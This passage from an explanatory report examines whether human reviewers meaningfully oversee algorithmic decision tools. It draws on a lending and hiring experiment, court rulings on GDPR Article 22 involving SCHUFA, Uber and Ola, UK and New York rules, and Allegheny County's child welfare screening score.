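The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring. These figures may be somewhat too high because the team had no separate data for a final test.

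Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it used, so professionals with the generic AI could see a woman lose marks for being a woman. The researchers also told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. These conditions were close to what Article 14 requires, since the reviewers knew the system's main weakness, could interpret its output and were free to override it every time.

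The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the project, wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

This cost the lenders money. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) calculate in their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, that lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 units for every 100 they lent, while the applicants it recommended would have repaid about 120. Lenders with the fair AI got back 107, while its recommended applicants would have repaid 115. Professionals without AI did no better than they would have by picking applicants at random.

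Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic AI, which gave lower grades to women and Italians, made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. According to the conference paper, it also turned the bias against men into one against women. In the full report, this reversal appears among male professionals, but across the whole group the bias against men shrank under both kinds of AI.

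The advice could change outcomes even though people mostly ignored it, because the generic AI pushed every choice in the same direction. The 477 professionals who had that AI made more than 5,700 choices, so an effect too weak to decide most individual cases could still show up in the total. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with either AI or with none.

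Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The experiment differed from real oversight in several ways. The work was five minutes of adding numbers rather than a real job, and the professionals had to choose somebody from each pair, so they could not reject both applicants or report a faulty system. More importantly, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same information. The clerk in the benefits office, by contrast, can read a note about a sick colleague and see that the overtime was temporary. The professionals had only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic AI had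 already taken into account, so they had little to add except their own preferences.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

A year before the experiment, Green (2022) had argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, which they mostly cannot do. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, emphasise human discretion, and seven call for oversight that is "meaningful".

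Green's first objection is that the evidence does not support these policies. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favor release. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Some of these reviewers accept too much advice and others reject too much, but both errors fit Green's point that people are bad at telling which recommendations to reject.

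Green's second objection is that human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, its errors matter and judges cannot be relied on to catch them. He thinks the court had little reason to allow the score with human oversight if it would not have allowed it without.

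Human review also lets managers and vendors take credit for a system's successes and blame its failures on the staff who operate it. Green points to Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when people criticised it, described it as a "second opinion" for staff to review. He argues that blaming the staff would be unfair even if review worked, because managers, not staff, chose the system.

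Green proposes a two-stage procedure instead of banning algorithms or removing the reviewers. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that its form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish this justification and get public review and approval before using the algorithm.

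Article 27 requires much less than this. The city must describe its oversight and notify an authority, but it does not have to show that the oversight works or get anyone's approval. Canada's process comes closer at level IV, where the Treasury Board can refuse approval.

One weakness of public approval is that voters who have never needed a housing allowance might happily approve a rule that works against shift workers, who are a small part of any city. The procedure could also delay useful tools. In the experiment, people who worked without AI chose no better than chance and favoured some groups, so keeping the old way of deciding can do harm too. Green partly allows for this by requiring evidence on whether the algorithm improves human decisions, which means comparing the two.

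### Designing for reviewers who fail

Laux accepts much of Green's evidence, though he notes that researchers still debate its strength, and he also proposes an institutional solution. His approach assumes that reviewers will fail, much as democracies hold regular elections and let courts review officials' actions because officials may be incompetent or dishonest. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and proposes six principles for applying it to AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

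In the benefits office, this might mean that two clerks decide doubtful cases together, that nobody reviews the same software for years, and that clerks give reasons a court could examine. Laux also distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from those who correct it afterwards, for example by auditing logs. People in either group can lack competence or have bad incentives, and these two problems need different remedies. Training may help an auditor who cannot read the logs, but it will not change the incentives of a clerk whose manager rewards speed.

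Another reply to Green is that a city could test its reviewers before relying on them. Green considers some improvement likely and mentions experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that any policy requiring fairness tests of an AI system also require tests of the decisions people make with it. The city could mix fifty files with known errors into a week's work and count how many the reviewers correct. It could also count how many good recommendations they wrongly change, which Article 14 gives it no reason to check. The Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, but it does not require anyone to measure how accurate the system and the reviewer are together.

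The experiment supports Green's first objection, at least against the idea that informed reviewers will prevent discrimination if they are free to override an AI's recommendations. The professionals had the warning, the explanation and the power to override, but the generic AI still worsened the treatment of Italians. The experiment gives less support to the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms, because these reviewers had no extra information and no feedback. Staff may do better when they have information the software lacks. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child welfare screeners overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

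The results also support testing people and software together. Testing the fair AI alone would have shown that it ignored nationality, but not that the professionals would still favour Germans when they used it. Changing the design to leave gender out of the model removed the gender bias, while a model that included gender nudged the people overseeing it towards bias.

The experiment is less useful for judging Laux's principles, since the professionals worked alone and nobody reviewed their choices. It does support his case for auditors who check decisions afterwards, because the bias against Italians only showed up across thousands of choices.

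Green's demand for public approval would still apply if clerks caught every error, because they would be applying a rule that somebody else had chosen. Article 27 does not require the city to put that rule to the public or to include test results in its notice, though the city could choose to do both before December 2027.

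## Laws whose reach depends on whether a human decides

The AI Act will require a city that uses high-risk software to appoint someone to oversee it. Several other laws restrict only the decisions that software makes alone, so appointing a reviewer can take a system outside them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this by including software that only assists an officer. Without such a clause, a city may escape the restrictions by having a clerk approve each recommendation, even if he never changes one. Courts and regulators then have to work out whether he is really deciding anything.

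### The word "solely"

The best-known law of this sort is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

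An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people who face these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

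If software alone refused the shift worker her housing allowance, she could ask for that information. If a clerk signed the refusal, the city could reply that the decision was not solely automated. She could still ask for her data and have mistakes corrected, but her recorded earnings of 1,300, 1,300 and 2,200 are correct, and she needs to see the formula. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) notes that academics have long disputed whether the right to information covers every kind of automated decision or only those under Article 22. If it covers every kind, she would still be entitled to the explanation after a clerk signed the refusal.

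### A credit score that counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a company could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to somebody else. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells scores that predict how likely a person is to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did.

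After a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

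SCHUFA's position left OQ with nobody to ask about the decision, because the lender that made it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

The CJEU considered whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with poor scores "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

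On this reasoning, a loan officer's signature on the refusal does not take the system outside Article 22, because the decision was already made when SCHUFA calculated the score. The judges rejected a narrower reading partly because it would create a risk of circumvention. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never invokes the right.

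The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring, but left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores, which that court seriously doubted. The ruling's reach also depends heavily on how banks behave. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding that refusals were nearly automatic. The CJEU set no percentage, so a lender that often lends to people with poor scores could argue that it does not draw strongly on the scores. But if lenders refuse nearly everybody with a poor score because of that score, it counts as a decision even if it is usually accurate.

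### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's human decision-makers were its own employees, unlike SCHUFA's, who worked for other companies. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud by drivers, and two members of its risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. Four drivers who lost their accounts this way asked to see how the decision was made. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary, records that a lower court in Amsterdam found no automated decision, because the two employees had the final say.

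The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber described internal protocols that told staff to look beyond the software's findings and consider other facts. But it did not explain how staff had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the judges saw no evidence that anybody had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case, Uber had not shown that the staff's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no figures or examples of cases in which the team talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

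The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview gives staff information that the software never had, though it doesn't prove that they were willing to change their minds.

The court found that Uber breached Article 22 in the three drivers' cases and wrongly refused them information about the automated decisions. It did not accept trade secrecy as grounds for a complete refusal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in the EU agency's database, records that in October 2023 a court found Uber had failed to comply, which cost the company €584,000.

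On the same day, the appeal court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case reports that the drivers wanted Ola to explain its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys. A poor score can lose a driver work even if the account stays open. The court treated the scoring, profiling and allocation as automated decisions that significantly affected the drivers, so Ola had to explain the logic behind them.

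Uber's suspensions later led to a much larger penalty, a fine of €824,990,000 that the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed in August 2026. A French human rights association had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or removed them for low customer ratings.

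Uber disputes this and plans to appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent removals, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, so a driver who lost a month's income in 2018 waited eight years for the regulator's decision.

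The Dutch authority has also tried to explain in advance what counts as a real reviewer. Its draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), notes that there are few court precedents. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the final version of July 2025, under which reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. The fourth Uber driver's case differed from the other three on a similar point.

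In 2026 the Dutch foundation WIE International sued Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and offers them journeys without human involvement, in breach of Article 22. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these claims. If they succeed, Uber could hardly solve the problem with a risk team, because nobody could review the fare for every journey while the passenger waits.

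### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten Article 22. *Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anybody applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

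The new rules also let organisations leave most significant decisions to software, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the change a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

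A British company therefore has less reason than a German one to stage a review, since it can do without a reviewer and offer the safeguards instead. It still has some reason, because a company whose reviewer is meaningfully involved doesn't owe people these safeguards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making) distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. If a clerk glances at the shift worker's file and the city successfully argues that this was meaningful involvement, she loses the right to have somebody look at it again, which she would have had if the software had refused her without the clerk.

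The Act also lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to stop employers from relying on token checks. They could also use it to declare that an entire process has meaningful human involvement, however little its reviewers do. The people affected would then find it much harder to argue, as the Uber drivers did, from the facts of their own case.

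The test is weaker for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision may not count as entirely automated even if the official only has an "accept" button and never reads the file. Police forces must meet the "meaningful" test, but they can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision with meaningful involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

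The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* explains that the rules apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The regulator plans to build on this guidance in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). A code seems to be needed, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

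The ICO found that many employers were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions without enough safeguards. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change the outcome. If a recruiter reads only the fifty applications that software ranked highest out of 1,000, nobody has reviewed the other 950, however well the recruiter assesses the fifty.

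### New York's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies specifically to automated employment decision tools. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects, or gives high scores to, people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

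The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation which "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, although it sounds nearly as broad as Canada's "assists or replaces". A tool falls under the law if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement.

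If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and the CV 20%, it can say that the law doesn't apply because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. If the score's weight rose to 41% and the CV's fell to 19%, the employer would need an audit. Most employers probably don't assign percentages, which makes it even easier to say that the recruiter decides. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and they don't have to publish that judgement or send it to the city.

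For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Because employers decide whether their own tools are covered, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking the law, had concluded that it didn't apply to them or used no such software. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group more than four-fifths as often as the most favoured group. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to conclude that its recruiters make the decisions and that the law therefore doesn't apply.

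The study covers only the law's first months. The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on its enforcement of the law up to mid-2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors called the city's information line about hiring tools, it failed to route three-quarters of their calls to the department. The auditors also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the department had found one problem.

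Complaints were bound to be a poor way to find these cases, because a candidate who hears nothing after applying for a job doesn't know that a score existed, let alone how much weight it had. OQ at least knew who had scored her, and the Uber drivers had a message closing their accounts. In New York, an employer that decides the law doesn't apply also skips the notice that might have prompted a complaint.

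### What a review log can prove

If an employer or a city claims that a person decides, somebody has to test the claim, which is difficult. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper gives reasons to doubt common assumptions about reviewers, including the assumption that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises it. The EDPS replies that if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

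The EDPS paper recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the system is acting on its own and arrange oversight accordingly, for example with screens that prompt staff to think for themselves. The EDPS says the paper does not interpret the law, so this presumption doesn't bring a system under Article 22. It is still a more cautious starting point than New York's, where the employer first decides whether the law covers it.

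Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the right to override the result, but heavy workloads and little training made this right hard to use, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A log of decisions at such an office would record that advisers mostly agreed with the software, but not the managers' instructions that produced this agreement.

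High agreement between reviewers and a system doesn't prove that the reviewers are rubber-stamping its output. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this rate may reflect trust in the tool, but says it raises questions about whether the officers judge independently. The ICO warned in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

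Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office closes 200 cases in an eight-hour day and agrees with the software in 198 of them. She has an average of 2.4 minutes per case, which may be plenty of time to compare a payslip with a form but far too little to read a disputed tenancy. She could also have divided her time sensibly. If she spent ten seconds on each of 190 simple files, she had about 45 minutes for each of the other ten.

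The two changes don't settle the matter either. The log contains only the number of changes, which equals the number of errors multiplied by the share she catches, if she never changes a correct recommendation. Two changes could mean that the software made about two errors and she caught nearly all of them, or that it made twenty and she caught a tenth.

Her manager can find the missing number with planted cases. The next day, 20 of her 200 files contain a recommendation that the manager has deliberately made wrong. The table shows the two possibilities.

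| | Careful reviewer, accurate software | Rubber stamp, poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on the first day | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Planted errors caught on the second day | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated real errors on the first day | About 2 | About 20 |
| Estimated wrong letters sent that day | Almost none | About 18 |

Twenty planted files are enough to tell these two reviewers apart, because a reviewer who catches one error in ten would find half of the planted errors less than once in 100,000 tries. Twenty is too few to tell a reviewer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 75%, and an error rate estimated from only two changes is rough. A city that wanted precise figures would have to plant more files over several weeks.

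X-ray screening already works in a similar way. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells them at once whether they noticed. This keeps screeners alert and measures how well they detect threats. The EDPS also cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could measure how these affected the radiologists' performance. Even experienced radiologists did significantly worse when the AI misled them.

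Uber told the Court of Appeal what its protocols required but had no figures to show what its staff did. It could have tested its risk team by planting drivers it knew to be innocent among the suspects. If records showed that the team had cleared most of them, the human review would have been much harder to dismiss as symbolic. A court might still want to know whether the staff had the authority to clear a driver in real cases, and whether the driver had a chance to speak.

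The method has practical problems. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, reviewers will look better than they are. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know they are being tested. The office must catch every planted file before a letter goes out. The method also requires a log, and some AI tools for writing police reports don't log their own drafts.

Planted files also need an answer key. In the benefits office that is the council's rule, so they cannot test the three-month average itself.

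## Child welfare call screeners and a risk score in Allegheny County

A manager can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, but it would be unethical to do this when the reviewers decide whether a child may be in danger. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault created a similar test by accident. For at least a year and a half, child welfare staff saw some wrong risk scores and did not know about the fault. Researchers later identified the wrong scores and examined how staff had responded to them. Their findings are the best evidence from real casework that people can correct a system's errors.

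### What a call screener sees

Call screeners at the county's Department of Human Services take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate less severe concerns such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), these less severe concerns made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017.

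The screener talks to the caller and looks up the family in county records. The screener then assesses the risk, recommends for or against an investigation, and only afterwards runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). A supervisor reads the report and the score and decides whether to investigate.

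The county has used the tool since August 2016 to give each report a score from 1 to 20. The tool is a statistical model, trained on past reports, that estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The original version had a second model, which estimated how likely somebody was to report the child again if the county did not investigate. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

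Some scores set a default decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives these rules:

| Score and household | What the screener sees | Default | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number | Investigate | Supervisor |
| 1 to 12, with all children 7 or older | A "low-risk protocol" label | Do not investigate | Supervisor |
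| Anything else | The number | None | No default to override |

In the original version, the county labeled the high-risk default a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override that too by documenting their reasons, and they often did. The county investigated only 61% of the reports with this flag.

Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they conclude when they visit a family. Researchers can therefore use an investigator's decision to open a case as a separate check on whether the screener was right to send someone.

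### What they did with the wrong scores

The fault made some database queries return zero, so the calculation could treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low. Analysts later recalculated the scores from the correct records, so researchers had both the displayed score and the correct one.

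De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these scores with screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports, excluding those that the county had to investigate. Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but to only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

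The screeners also did well with the most serious reports, those whose correct score should have triggered a mandatory investigation. They investigated these at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

There is less evidence that screeners resisted false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool flagged as mandatory, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. In a later analysis of the data, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) found only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these than similar reports without a flag, and investigators were less likely to find that the family needed services. This hints at automation bias, but 41 reports are too few to establish it.

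Screeners who ignored the tool would also have appeared to resist its errors. To rule this out, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016. The share of reports investigated, among those that had or would have had a mandatory flag, rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. The screeners had therefore changed which families they sent investigators to, without following every score.

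The errors were not random, which limits what the study can prove. The software could only lose history that a family already had, so underscored families may have been riskier in ways that a screener could hear on the phone. Screeners were also well placed to catch these errors, because the missing records were in the database they had just searched. It is harder to know whether they would notice if the model gave too much weight to a correct record. The recalculated score is also only what the model would have produced from the right records, and does not establish whether a child was safe.

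### Why screeners could catch errors

The most likely explanation is that screeners had information that did not come from the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could open the family's records. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which supports the opposite conclusion, the reviewers had only the facts the model had already used. The Allegheny screeners also formed a view before they saw the score, so they could compare the two.

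Screeners also had more time than the clerk with forty files, since a typical report took 30 to 60 minutes. The process broke down in late 2017, when staff were missing and calls were increasing. Screeners began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before doing the full review or running the tool. Some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. The department admits it was lucky to notice, because front-line managers had not reported the problem. It now monitors how long each report waits.

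De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that experience might also have helped, because many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. They found that newer staff followed the score more closely than senior staff, but found no evidence that experience made anyone better at compensating for the fault. This is mildly reassuring for an office whose experienced staff will eventually leave, though even the newer screeners could search the records themselves.

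A screener could recommend against the score, but only a supervisor could override a mandatory flag. In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, which the department summarises in its 2024 review, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also did not know which data it used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. Yet screeners had corrected many of its errors, so knowing the family seems to have mattered more for this job than understanding the model.

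The screeners' corrections fixed individual families' reports but did not get the tool repaired. In a survey for the county, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. The tool showed a score without the records behind it, so nobody could see that a count of earlier reports had become zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the records might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded screeners to stop checking the originals. The county has since added a way for staff to report surprising scores, and in 2019 it was building software to detect sudden changes in the data.

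### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, investigating every report with a score of 15 or more. The county never proposed this. They originally calculated a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with 9 points when workers decided with the tool's help. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, published corrected figures:

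| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races, which explains part of its larger racial gap. But the gap was also larger in relative terms. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16% more likely when workers used it. The cut-off of 15 also produces one of the largest gaps for the tool, although the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off that Cheng and colleagues tried.

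The workers prevented a disparity that the tool would have added, but they hardly reduced the existing one. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that introducing the tool did not change racial disparities. They saw no sign that screeners treated scores differently according to a child's race. The difference came from the other factors that screeners considered. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's current situation and checked the records only for evidence of drug abuse.

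The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. The tool alone did better than the workers by 4.5 points in the first analysis and worse by 2 in the second. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure partly because an investigation can itself lead to a removal, so the decision affects the outcome used to check it.

Later studies are more favourable to the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2023), whose work the department summarises, used reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison. They estimated that it cut the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 points to 1.8. After rebuilding the model, the county commissioned a second evaluation from Stanford University, covering October 2019 to March 2021. The evaluation found a 32% smaller gap in investigations, according to the Allegheny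 County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), but the reduction was not statistically significant. The pandemic and other policy changes fell in the same period. The share of investigated children who had a case opened fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, where the tool had no role.

A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids some of these problems. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that access to a similar tool reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, although the size of the effect is uncertain. There is reasonable evidence that a score can make screening fairer when people still make the decisions, and that the Allegheny score would have made screening less fair if used alone.

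### What the outside reviews changed

Before launching the tool, the county asked two academics, Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley and Tim Dare of the University of Auckland, to review its ethics. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that they found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The county calls this review independent, but its 2019 FAQ lists both reviewers' universities among those whose researchers won the contract to develop the tool.

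The reviewers advised the county to compare the risk of wrongly stigmatising a family with the same risk under existing practice. The county restricts who sees the score and trains staff to expect false alarms, which should limit that harm. It published a response to the review and went ahead, and its FAQ does not mention any resulting change to the model. Unlike a research ethics board, the reviewers had no continuing role, so they could not withdraw their approval if, for instance, they learned that the scores had been wrong.

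The county also held six meetings about the project. Three were early discussions with outside stakeholders and funders, and three were open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The department says this feedback influenced the project throughout, but doesn't name any decision that changed as a result.

The evaluations and the screeners' own complaints had clearer effects. The county paid Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, to study how staff used the tool, and Stanford to study its results. According to the department's summary of the *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), the county was identifying more children who needed help without investigating more children overall. But individual screeners had not become more consistent, and children whom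 the county did not investigate were just as likely to be reported again.

In November 2018 the county replaced the first version. It dropped the prediction of repeat reports, which was only weakly related to serious harm and relied on calls from the public, the most racially disproportionate step in the process. It also added the current allegation to the model because screeners asked for it. The developers had left it out because they thought screeners could judge it themselves.

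Criticism from civil liberties groups has had less visible effect. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 2023 ACLU analysis that found the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. The first finding is consistent with the studies of the racial gap, because the tool could narrow the gap without closing it. The second concerns the score's inputs, which the studies of screeners' overrides did not address.

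Federal officials have been looking into possible disability discrimination since 2022. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an investigation published on Substack, reports that the inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026. That month, a federal programme closed its first round of applications for $6 million in grants to try out predictive tools in child welfare, including risk scores for hotline calls.

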